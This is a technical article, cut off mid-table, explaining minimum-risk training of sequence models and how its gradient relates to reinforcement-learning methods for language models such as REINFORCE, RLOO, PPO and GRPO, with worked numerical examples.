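# Minimum-risk training of sequence models and its relation to reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

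## What minimum-risk training is and the problem it addresses

Minimum-risk training tunes a text-generating model on a score of its whole output. The model produces several outputs for the same input, a program scores each one, and training shifts probability towards the outputs with better scores. In machine translation the score is usually BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that an output shares with a human translation. In speech recognition it is usually an error rate. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) brought the method to neural translation systems, but the idea comes from older work on speech and translation. The reinforcement learning that developers use to fine-tune large language models is closely related, because it also raises the average score of outputs that the model generates.

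### Sequence models and likelihood training

A sequence model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes the input x and the tokens written so far, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole output y with N tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

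A sequence model defines a probability distribution over complete texts as well as over next tokens. If it gives the three tokens of a short output the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole output has probability 0.36, the product of the three. Minimum-risk training depends on this distribution over complete texts.

Likelihood training is the standard way to set the model's weights. The training data pair each input with a reference output, such as a sentence with its human translation, and training raises the log-probability that the model gives the reference. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum of the log-probabilities of each reference token given the reference tokens before it. Researchers also call this objective cross-entropy, and they call feeding in the reference's earlier tokens "teacher forcing". The objective is smooth in the weights, and every token of every reference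 contributes to it.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) identified two mismatches between this procedure and the way people use the finished model, one in the text the model conditions on and the other in the quantity that training improves.

### Exposure bias

During likelihood training, the model always continues from a correct prefix taken from the reference. In use there is no reference, so it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias. A translation model that gets an early word wrong must then continue from a prefix unlike those in its training data, which can lead to more errors.

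An early remedy was to mix the model's own words into the training prefixes. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio and colleagues proposed starting with correct prefixes and gradually replacing more of their tokens with generated ones. But the target at each position is still the reference token, whatever the model has written. Ranzato and colleagues gave the example of the reference "I took a long walk". If the model has produced "I took a walk", the fifth target is still "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" a second time.

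Some tasks provide a correct next step from any position. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a system that searches for documents in several steps. The known set of relevant passages provides a label for every state the system can reach, including those it reaches by mistake. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that for free text, working out the best next word after an arbitrary prefix is generally intractable. Scoring the finished output avoids the need to find that word.

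Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English model on medical text and also tested it on IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They compared the probabilities the model gave to each correct translation and to a "distractor", a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. On the unfamiliar domains, the likelihood-trained model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that the two were about equally probable, so a translation that started wrong lost little probability later on. Annotators judged 33–35% of the unfamiliar-domain translations to be hallucinations, meaning fluent text unrelated to the source, against 1–2% on medical text, although the training mismatch was the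 same in both cases. Wang and Sennrich concluded that the practical importance of exposure bias varies substantially with the dataset, and they cited earlier work arguing that the literature overstates error propagation.

Newer measurements also show a gap. In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), a small model learns to imitate a larger one. It diverges more from the larger model overall when it continues from its own text than when it continues from reference text, and the difference widens with length. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026), a model generates streams of market messages, and error builds up over a 500-message continuation. More likelihood training left the rate of build-up about the same (+3.9%, with a confidence interval from −6% to +14%), while training on a signal based on whole sequences cut it by 26%. Market messages are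 very different from prose, but the comparison separates the effect of the training signal from the effect of training longer.

Exposure bias is better understood as a measurable gap that depends on the task than as a law of exponential decay. The stronger claim, that accuracy decays exponentially with length, assumes that each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, so an output of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, fewer than one in a hundred 500-token outputs would be entirely correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the errors of a large language model are not independent. The model can attend to its earlier text as it continues, and error rates fall at some points in a sequence.

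### Metrics

The second mismatch is between the token loss and the metric people use to judge a system. For a given input, the likelihood loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the reference, so it treats probability placed on a good paraphrase the same as probability placed on nonsense. A metric instead scores a whole output, usually by comparing it with a reference.

BLEU has long been the most common metric in translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in *BLEU* (2002) as a cheap substitute for human evaluations that could take months. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of those four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the output is too short.

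Take the reference "the cat is on the mat" and the output "the cat is on mat":

- All 5 single words match, as do 3 of 4 word pairs, 2 of 3 triples and 1 of 2 runs of four.
- The product of 1, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.707.
- The output has 5 words and the reference has 6, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 6/5), or 0.819.
- BLEU is 0.707 × 0.819, or about 0.58.

Each word can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, an output of "the" repeated seven times has a single-word precision of 2/7, instead of the perfect precision it would have without this rule.

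Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for a whole test set, where the quirks of individual sentences average out. Training needs a score for each sentence, and BLEU can give a reasonable translation zero. "A cat sits on the mat" scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference above. Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe the usual fix, which adds one to the numerator and denominator of each fraction for runs of two or more words. The paraphrase then scores 0.43, but the ungrammatical "the cat is on mat" scores 0.65, so a system trained on this score learns to prefer the ungrammatical sentence.

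ROUGE, common in summarisation, measures how much of the reference the output recovers. ROUGE-2, for example, is the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that appear in the output. Word error rate, the standard in speech recognition, is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the transcript into the reference, divided by the reference's length. Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks that predict human ratings of a translation. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) used a measure of similarity in meaning as a training target, noting that BLEU fails to give partial credit.

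### Why a metric gives no useful derivative

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This computation cannot be done through a metric because metrics apply to discrete words.

Suppose the reference translation is "the cat is on the mat". A model gives that sentence probability 0.49 and "the cat is on mat" probability 0.51, and the system outputs the likelier one, which has a BLEU score of 0.58. A small change in the weights moves the probabilities to 0.495 and 0.505. This is an improvement, but the output and its score stay the same, so the derivative is zero. Once the correct sentence's probability passes 0.5, the score jumps to 1, and the derivative is undefined at the jump. *Minimum Risk Annealing for Training Log-Linear Models* (Smith and Eisner,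 2006) plotted the score against the weights for a real translation system and found flat regions separated by steps, with several local optima. Learned metrics have the same problem. COMET is a differentiable network, but gradients from its score still can't pass through the discrete choice of words to reach the translation model's weights.

By contrast, the average score, which weights each sentence's BLEU by its probability, rises from 0.785 to 0.787 after the small change. Each sentence's BLEU stays the same, but the probabilities change, and they are smooth functions of the model's weights.

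### Risk and the candidate set

Minimum-risk training optimises this average. Let Δ(y, y*) be the loss of output y against the reference y*, a number that is lower for better outputs. A reward is the same score with the opposite sign. With BLEU as the reward, the loss is simply minus BLEU. The risk for one input is the expected loss over everything the model might write:

R = Σ P(y | x) × Δ(y, y*), summed over all possible outputs y

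Training lowers the total of this quantity over all training inputs. Shen and colleagues illustrated it with an imaginary input with only three possible translations, whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5, so the first is best and the second is worst. Four models distribute their probability over the three translations as follows.

| | Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
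| Translation 1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Translation 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Translation 3 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Risk | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

For Model 1, the risk is 0.2 × (−1.0) + 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.50. This is the highest risk of the four, because the model ranks the translations in reverse order of quality. Model 2 ranks the worst translation last and has a risk of −0.61. Model 3 ranks all the translations correctly and has a risk of −0.71. Model 4 keeps that order but gives the best translation more probability, which lowers the risk to −0.83.

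If Translation 1 is the reference, likelihood depends only on the probability in the first row, while risk depends on all three probabilities. A model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have the same likelihood as Model 3, but its risk would be −0.69 instead of −0.71 because it gives a higher probability to the worst translation than to the middling one.

Shen and colleagues' reading of the table, that lower risk brings the model's ranking into line with the metric's, is only partly true. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 put the last two translations in the wrong order but still give a risk of −0.81, well below Model 3's. The lowest possible risk here is −1.0, which a model reaches by putting all its probability on Translation 1. The objective favours concentrating probability on the best output, and ranks the others correctly only to the extent that doing so lowers the risk.

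Real tasks have far too many possible outputs to list. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words. Shen and colleagues therefore used a small candidate set in place of all possible outputs. For each input, they drew 100 translations from the model, removed duplicates and added the reference. They then rescaled the candidates' probabilities to sum to one and computed the risk over that set alone.

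### Origins in speech recognition and statistical translation

Speech researchers were already optimising error measures in the 1980s and 1990s. *Minimum Classification Error Rate Methods for Speech Recognition* (Juang, Chou and Lee, 1997) contrasts two ways of designing a recogniser, estimating the distribution of the data and directly minimising the rate of classification errors. The criterion in *Minimum Phone Error* (Povey and Woodland, 2002) is very close to the later minimum-risk formula. It averages the accuracy of the candidate sentences, counted in phones (single speech sounds), weighting each sentence by its likelihood, and so is a risk with the sign reversed.

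In translation, the starting point was *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003). Systems of that period ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of a few features, such as phrase probabilities, a language-model score and a length penalty. Och tuned the weights to minimise the error of the top-ranked translation. Och's method relies on the fact that, along any line through the space of weights, the error stays constant except where a different translation takes first place. A program can therefore find all those points and choose the best interval between them. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008) describes the procedure as computing the exact error surface for each feature on a given set of candidates, then picking the best values. Neubig and Watanabe judged error to be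 perhaps the most commonly used loss in the translation systems of their day.

Smith and Eisner minimized the risk instead of the error of the top translation. They raised each candidate's probability to a power γ before rescaling. At γ = 0 all candidates have equal weight, at γ = 1 the weights are the model's own probabilities, and as γ grows the most likely candidate's weight approaches 1. They started training with a smooth, nearly uniform distribution and sharpened it in stages to avoid poor local optima early on. Shen and colleagues' method has the same kind of exponent, which they call alpha.

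Smith and Eisner tuned eight weights on 200 sentence pairs per language and tested on 2,000 sentences. Compared with Och's method, which minimizes error directly, minimum-risk training raised BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 10.27 to 16.43 for Finnish–English, from 26.16 to 27.31 for French–English and from 20.94 to 21.30 for German–English. Likelihood training of the same weights reached only 5.02, 5.31 and 7.43. Minimum-risk training therefore had a large advantage over likelihood training in all three languages, but over Och's method only in Finnish. Och had earlier found that smoothing the error made almost no difference.

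The choice mattered more with neural networks. Searching along one weight at a time works for eight weights but is impractical for millions, whereas the risk can be differentiated with respect to all the weights at once. Shen and colleagues started from a likelihood-trained network, used smoothed sentence-level BLEU as the reward, and reported better translations than with likelihood training alone.

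### The same problem in the language of reinforcement learning

In the same year, Ranzato and colleagues reached a similar objective through reinforcement learning, which studies an agent that takes actions and receives a reward, a number that measures success. In text generation, the agent is the sequence model and an action is the choice of the next token. The policy gives each action its probability, so here it is the model's distribution over next tokens. A sample is an output drawn at random from the policy, token by token. The model receives the reward, such as a BLEU or ROUGE-2 score, only when the output is complete. Ranzato and colleagues defined their loss as the negative expected reward, which is the same quantity as the risk, and estimated it from a single sample, whereas Shen and colleagues used a set of samples.

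These terms fit translation models slightly awkwardly. An agent usually acts in an environment that responds to it, such as a game or a physical space. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* points out that a translation model has no such environment, since its next state depends only on the words it has just written. A developer can therefore generate as many outputs for one input as the computing budget allows and compare them, which makes a candidate set possible.

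Both groups also started from a likelihood-trained model. Ranzato and colleagues explained that learning from a random initial policy is extremely difficult with so many possible outputs, because a model that writes random words almost never earns a reward.

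## How a non-differentiable score produces a gradient

### The log-derivative identity

In the risk, Σ P(y) × Δ(y), the model's weights determine the probabilities P but have no influence on the losses Δ. "The cat is on mat" has a BLEU score of 0.58 however likely the model is to write it. If ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the weights, the gradient of the risk is

∇R = Σ Δ(y) × ∇P(y)

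No derivative of the metric appears here. But the sum runs over every possible output, and it is not yet an average that a program could estimate by sampling. The log-derivative identity makes it one. The gradient of log P(y) equals ∇P(y) / P(y), so ∇P(y) equals P(y) × ∇log P(y), and substituting this gives

∇R = Σ P(y) × Δ(y) × ∇log P(y)

The gradient is the average of Δ(y) × ∇log P(y) over outputs that the model generates. A program can estimate it by sampling some outputs and averaging this product over them. Shannon (2017) trained speech recognisers this way in *Optimizing expected word error rate via sampling for speech recognition*, sampling transcripts from lattices, which are compact graphs of the likely transcripts of a recording. In reinforcement learning, the same estimate is called REINFORCE. It raises the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward.

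Likelihood training computes ∇log P only for the reference, while minimum-risk training computes it for the model's own outputs and multiplies each gradient by that output's loss. The loss enters only as a number, so a developer can replace BLEU with word error rate without changing the rest of the program. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that the number can also come from human feedback, with no reference translation.

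A single score for the whole output does not identify which words were wrong. The log-probability of "the cat is on mat" is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the same loss multiplies the gradient of each term, even though the only mistake is a missing "the". The model can learn which choice mattered only from comparisons with outputs that differ in that choice.

The identity also gives a zero gradient when all the scores are equal. If every possible output has the same loss c, then ∇R = c × Σ ∇P(y), and this sum is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. This is why minimum-risk training starts from a likelihood-trained model. *COMO* (Lyu and Ke, 2026) trained a model to read pictures of molecules and write them in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. The model first had five epochs of likelihood training, since with random weights it would write only invalid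 strings and earn no reward.

Their reward also gives partial credit. A valid molecule scores 0.1, plus up to 0.5 for similarity to the correct one and another 0.4 for an exact match. A valid molecule with a similarity of 0.8 therefore scores 0.5, and an exact match scores 1. If only exact matches were rewarded, a set of candidates without a correct answer would produce no gradient, even if some were close.

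### The training algorithm

Phan, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation*, applied minimum-risk training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion weights. The model's task was to convert reports of power cuts into a standard XML format. For each training example, their program does the following:

1. It samples several candidate outputs from the current model, without tracking gradients.
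2. It scores each candidate against the reference. The loss is one minus the sentence's BLEU score.
3. It runs the model over each finished candidate again to compute the candidate's log-probability, this time tracking gradients.
4. It multiplies the log-probabilities by the sharpness alpha, exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one.
5. It multiplies each candidate's loss by its rescaled probability and adds up the products. The total is the renormalised risk.
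6. It backpropagates from that total and updates the weights.

Phan and colleagues write the fourth step with a temperature τ that divides the log-probabilities, which is the same as setting alpha to 1/τ.

The model generates each candidate one token at a time, then processes it again for training, because storing everything that backpropagation needs during generation would take a lot of memory. In the second pass, the model can process all the tokens in parallel, exactly as it processes a reference in likelihood training. The candidate's text is fixed by then, so the gradient flows only through its probability.

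The scoring step can run any software. In Lyu and Ke's system, it predicts each candidate's chemical bonds, converts the result into a molecule, expands abbreviations and checks the molecule with a chemistry library. Each candidate therefore gets the same reward it would get in real use.

The extra computation in minimum-risk training makes it slower than likelihood training. Shen and colleagues' cluster of 20 GPUs processed 20,000 batches an hour in likelihood training and 13,000 in minimum-risk training. In Lyu and Ke's experiments, adding minimum-risk steps to likelihood training lengthened an epoch from about 1.5 hours to 4.5.

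It takes less computation to generate all the candidates once, before training starts. But Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) point out in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* that these candidates become stale. After even one update, the model may already separate the good candidates from the bad, and the old set contains none of the mistakes the model makes now.

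### The gradient of the renormalised risk

Steps 4 and 5 replace the full risk with a sum over the candidate set S. The rescaled probability of a candidate is

Q(y) = P(y)^α / Z, where Z is the sum of P(y′)^α over the candidates y′ in S

and the renormalised risk is the sum of Q(y) × Δ(y) over the same candidates. Applying the log-derivative identity to Q gives a gradient of Σ Q(y) × Δ(y) × ∇log Q(y). Since log Q(y) = α log P(y) − log Z, its gradient has two parts, α∇log P(y) and −∇log Z. The second part is the same for every candidate, and ∇log Z works out as α times the average of ∇log P over the candidates, weighted by Q. Collecting the terms gives

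∇R̃ = α × Σ Q(y) × (Δ(y) − Δ̄) × ∇log P(y)

where R̃ is the renormalised risk and Δ̄ is the candidates' mean loss under Q. Each candidate's coefficient, Q(y) × (Δ(y) − Δ̄), depends on how much better or worse than that mean it is.

Take Model 1 from the earlier table, which gives three translations the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Their losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. With α = 1 and all three in the candidate set, Q equals P and the mean loss is −0.50. The coefficients are

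- 0.2 × (−1.0 + 0.5) = −0.10 for Translation 1
- 0.5 × (−0.3 + 0.5) = +0.10 for Translation 2
- 0.3 × (−0.5 + 0.5) = 0 for Translation 3

Suppose the model computes its probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling three adjustable scores, one for each translation. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step of size 1 adds 0.10 to the first score, subtracts 0.10 from the second and leaves the third unchanged. The probabilities become 0.227, 0.465 and 0.308, and the risk falls from −0.50 to −0.52. The third probability rises slightly even though its score is unchanged, because rescaling divides the probability lost by the second translation between the other two.

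The mean loss in the formula acts as a baseline, the typical score that reinforcement learning subtracts from each reward. The losses −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5 are all negative, so without a baseline, descent raises the probability of whichever translation the program draws, including the worst. Over many draws, the updates still average out to the right gradient because the best translation gets the largest increase, but any single update can be badly wrong. With a baseline of −0.5, drawing the worst translation lowers its probability. GRPO, a method now common for language models, also subtracts the mean reward of a group of outputs.

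Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, subtract the average number of word errors from each candidate's error count in two versions of their loss. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy when they average the loss over random samples, but has no effect when they use a list of candidates with rescaled probabilities. The rescaled probabilities sum to one, so subtracting a constant from every candidate's loss shifts the total by that constant and leaves the gradient, which already includes a baseline, unchanged.

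In *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017) concluded from this formula that minimum-risk training is a special case of REINFORCE, with the expected loss as the baseline and alpha as part of the learning rate. This is true for the full risk, but only partly true for a small candidate set, because alpha also changes Q and Q is a distribution over the candidates alone.

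Because Q is normalised over the candidates alone, it depends only on the ratios between their probabilities. Three candidates with probabilities 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 have the same Q, and the same renormalised risk, as three with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, although in the first case 90% of the probability lies on unscored outputs. Edunov and colleagues found that this caused a problem when they added the reference to the candidate set, as Shen and colleagues had done. The model learned to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly more probable than the other candidates. This ruined the candidates it generated next, so they left the reference out. Prabhavalkar and colleagues instead add a small amount of the likelihood loss, which depends on the reference's actual probability rather than on a ratio.

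### What alpha does

Like Smith and Eisner's exponent γ, alpha controls how strongly Q concentrates on the more likely candidates. The table gives the coefficients for the same three translations at different values of alpha, leaving out the factor of alpha in front of the sum.

| Alpha | Q | Mean loss | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.60 | −0.133, +0.100, +0.033 |
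| 1 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.100, +0.100, 0 |
| 2 | 0.11, 0.66, 0.24 | −0.42 | −0.061, +0.080, −0.019 |
| 10 | 0.00, 0.99, 0.01 | −0.30 | −0.0001, +0.0013, −0.0012 |

When alpha is near zero, the best translation gets the strongest push even though the model rarely generates it, but the factor alpha in front of the sum shrinks the whole gradient towards zero. When alpha is exactly zero, the renormalised risk is the plain average of the losses, which doesn't depend on the model's weights.

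At α = 10, Q gives nearly all its probability to the likeliest translation. The mean loss is then almost equal to that translation's own loss, so all the coefficients in the gradient are tiny and training barely raises the probability of the best translation. As α goes to infinity, the renormalised risk becomes the error of the top-ranked candidate. This is the step function that Och minimised by line search, and it is flat almost everywhere.

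Shen and colleagues tried three values of alpha on Chinese–English translation. A value of 0.1 lowered BLEU sharply, 0.005 improved it significantly and consistently, and 0.0001 gave lower scores than 0.005. Neubig (2016), in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adopted 0.005 for Japanese–English, with 20 samples per sentence instead of 100.

These values look odd next to the table, where α = 1 seems reasonable, because real sentences have far more extreme probabilities than the table's examples. Suppose two candidate translations have log-probabilities of −20 and −40, a plausible gap between sentences of different lengths. At α = 1, the first gets about 485 million times as much weight as the second, so the second has almost no effect. The ratio is 7.4 at α = 0.1, 1.1 at 0.005, and 1.002 at 0.0001. The best setting in the sweep weights the candidates almost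 equally.

It is less clear why 0.0001 did worse. Going from 0.005 to 0.0001 hardly changes the ratio, but it makes the factor in front of the gradient 50 times smaller, so the model learns more slowly unless the optimiser compensates for the scale of the gradient. The sweep changed both the balance between candidates and the step size, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Edunov and colleagues do not use alpha, but they divide each candidate's log-probability by its number of tokens before rescaling, to make the scores of short and long outputs comparable. This has a similar effect to alpha. A 20-token sentence gets a sharpness of 1/20, or 0.05, and a 200-token sentence gets 0.005.

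Lyu and Ke trained successfully with alpha set to 1.0, 200 times the 0.005 that Shen and colleagues used. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, so their candidates probably differ much less in probability than 100 freely sampled translations do. The right value of alpha seems to depend on how far apart the candidates' log-probabilities are.

### Why duplicates matter

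There are two consistent ways to estimate an average over the model's outputs. One is to draw outputs at random and weight each draw equally, since likely outputs are already drawn more often. The other is to list distinct outputs and weight each by its probability. Prabhavalkar and colleagues use both. They give each of N random samples a weight of 1/N, and they weight the best distinct transcripts from beam search by their rescaled probabilities.

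Drawing outputs at random from the model and then weighting them by probability counts the probability twice. An output that is twice as likely as another appears twice as often, and each appearance has twice the weight, so it has four times the influence. With α = 1 and many samples, the three translations have influence proportional to the squares of their probabilities, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.09, which gives the coefficients in the α = 2 row of the table. Overcounting the bad translation raises the mean loss to −0.42, so the third translation's loss of −0.5 is now better than average, and the translation is pushed upwards when it should stay where it is.

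Shen and colleagues avoid this by removing duplicates when they build the candidate set, so the set often has fewer than 100 translations. They found it inefficient to require a full set of distinct translations, since a model that concentrates its probability on a few sentences keeps producing the same ones.

When alpha is very small, keeping the duplicates does little harm. Q is almost flat, so each draw counts about equally, and the update is close to REINFORCE with the mean as its baseline, multiplied by alpha. Sakaguchi and colleagues' view of alpha as part of the learning rate is then nearly exact. If duplicates are removed instead, a translation drawn 60 times has the same influence as one drawn once. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suggest that this extra weight on unlikely outputs could speed up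 learning.

Lyu and Ke's published algorithm has no step for removing duplicates. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares each token's probability before rescaling, and weighting with α = 1 then multiplies by the molecule's probability again. A likely molecule's influence therefore grows roughly with the cube of its probability.

### A case where the update misses the best model

Even without double counting, the average update from small candidate sets does not point in the direction of the true gradient. Choshen and colleagues proved this with a small example. A model has a single weight θ between 0 and 0.5, and three possible outputs:

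| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

Raising θ makes the best output more likely, but it also makes the worst one more likely, at a rate that increases with θ. The expected reward is θ + 0.5 × (1 − θ − 2θ²), which simplifies to 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ². Its only peak is 0.5625, at θ = 0.25.

When the model is trained on the renormalised objective with two samples at a time and α = 1, the gradient is zero if both samples are the same output, because there is nothing to compare. Choshen and colleagues computed the gradient for each possible pair, weighted it by the chance of drawing that pair, and found that the average update is positive up to θ ≈ 0.295 and negative beyond it. Training with small enough steps therefore settles near 0.295 from any starting point above zero. A model that starts below the true optimum of 0.25 passes it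 on the way.

We can see why by also splitting the true gradient into comparisons between pairs of outputs. For a pair with probabilities p and q, the renormalised update equals the pair's contribution to the true gradient multiplied by 2pq/(p + q)². This factor is 0.5 when the two outputs are equally likely and falls towards zero as one becomes much more likely than the other. At θ = 0.25, the outputs have probabilities 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625, which gives the following:

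| Pair | Contribution to the true gradient | Factor | Contribution to the renormalised update |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | −0.125 | 0.44 | −0.056 |
| a and c | +0.563 | 0.41 | +0.230 |
| b and c | −0.438 | 0.28 | −0.122 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.05 |

The factor differs between pairs, so it changes more than the step size. Because c is five times as likely as b, the factor shrinks the comparison between them the most, and that comparison is the main term lowering θ. The total is therefore positive, and θ keeps rising. Removing duplicates makes no difference here, because a pair of identical samples contributes no gradient.

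The training also fails to maximise the average value of its own objective, which peaks near θ = 0.32, because the program treats the candidates as fixed when it computes the gradient. It does not account for how changing θ also changes which pairs it will draw.

Choshen and colleagues call the renormalised method theoretically ill-founded on these grounds. The proof establishes that the method can converge to a model that is not a maximum of the expected reward, so there is no general guarantee that it will reach one. It doesn't show that much reward is lost. At θ = 0.295, the expected reward is 0.5605, compared with a maximum of 0.5625, which is about 97% of the possible improvement over θ = 0. Choshen and colleagues add that a different parameterisation could put this value of θ arbitrarily far from the optimal one, but that wouldn't change the output probabilities at either point, so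 the expected rewards would stay the same.

The example also depends on the link between a and b. If the model could set the three probabilities independently, both methods would push all the probability onto a. Real networks use the same weights for every output, so such links exist in them, but this example doesn't show how much they matter.

*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) gives an unbiased alternative that uses a set of distinct samples. The program draws one output, excludes it, draws the next from the remainder, and so on. It then weights each output by the probability that it was drawn first, given the resulting set.

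Suppose three translations have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the program draws two without replacement, getting Translations 1 and 2. The chance of drawing 1 and then 2 is 0.2 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.125, and the chance of the reverse order is 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.2. Each translation's correct weight is the chance of the order in which it comes first, divided by the total for both orders. This gives 0.125/0.325 = 0.38 for Translation 1 and 0.2/0.325 = 0.62 for Translation 2, whereas renormalising the original probabilities would give 0.29 and 0.71. Renormalising favours outputs that were already likely, so its weights average 0.16, 0.55 and 0.29 over all the sets the program might draw, while the correct weights average exactly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

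Kool and colleagues also use the other samples in the set to derive a baseline that keeps the gradient unbiased. They say that most methods for training on sequences of discrete decisions are biased and depend on likelihood training beforehand, and they list the methods of Shen and colleagues and Edunov and colleagues among these.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept that the renormalised estimates are biased but reply that this has not hindered the method's success in practice. They adapted a German–English system trained on one data set to another, made up of talks. BLEU rose from 20.35 to 24.53 with REINFORCE and an average-reward baseline, and to 27.08 with renormalised minimum-risk training, so the biased method can beat an unbiased one. But minimum-risk training used five samples per sentence where REINFORCE used one, which makes its gradient less noisy and lets it compare samples for the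 same sentence. The experiment doesn't show how well five samples with unbiased weights would have done.

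## How the update compares with reinforcement learning of language models

The reinforcement-learning methods now in use on language models differ mainly in one number per output. For a prompt x, the program samples a group of G outputs, y₁ to y_G, and a scorer gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Training then moves the weights in the direction

(1/G) × Σ Aᵢ × ∇log P(yᵢ | x)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of output i. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes training methods in this way, by where the outputs come from, where the reward comes from, and what coefficient multiplies each gradient. Likelihood training also fits the description, with human-written outputs and a coefficient of 1. The renormalised risk fits it too. Since a reward is a loss with the opposite sign, its coefficient is α × Q(yᵢ) × (rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the mean reward under the candidate weights Q.

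### The methods in one notation

The simplest form of REINFORCE sets Aᵢ = rᵢ. With a baseline b, it sets Aᵢ = rᵢ − b. If b doesn't depend on output i, subtracting it changes the noise in the update but not the average. Translation researchers took the reward from a metric such as BLEU and usually drew one sample per sentence, so they couldn't compute the baseline from other samples for the same sentence. Kiegeland and Kreutzer subtracted a running average of earlier rewards. Ranzato and colleagues predicted a separate baseline for each word from the model's internal state.

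The leave-one-out variant, RLOO, draws several outputs and uses the mean reward of the other G − 1 as the baseline for each. A little algebra shows that this gives

Aᵢ = G/(G − 1) × (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is now the plain mean of the group. RLOO therefore uses each output's deviation from the group mean, stretched slightly. Language-model developers took it up for training on human preferences, where the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer.

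PPO (proximal policy optimisation) was the earlier standard method for that purpose. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from each point in the output. In the simplest setting, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted just before that token, so different tokens in one output can have different advantages. *DeepSeekMath* lists the value model's size as a drawback, since it is usually about as large as the language model. It is also hard to train a value model to be accurate at every token, because the reward arrives only at the last one.

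GRPO drops the value model and compares each output with its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an output gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 solutions to each maths question and scored them with a reward model whose training labels came from the correctness of answers. Later work on reasoning often uses a checker instead, a program that compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0.

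Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It removes GRPO's divisions by σ and by output length. They used it on maths problems, with rewards based on checking the answers. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSPO, which was developed for Alibaba's Qwen models. GSPO keeps GRPO's advantages but applies a single correction for outdated samples to each whole response. The reward is a verifier's score between 0 and 1 for each response.

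Suppose three outputs have rewards of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.6. These rewards are the negated losses of the three translations from the earlier examples.

| Method | Baseline | Advantages | Typical source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | None | 1.0, 0.3, 0.5 | Metric |
| RLOO | Mean of the other two: 0.4, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.6, −0.45, −0.15 | Model of human preferences |
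| PPO | Value model's prediction | Vary by token | Model of human preferences |
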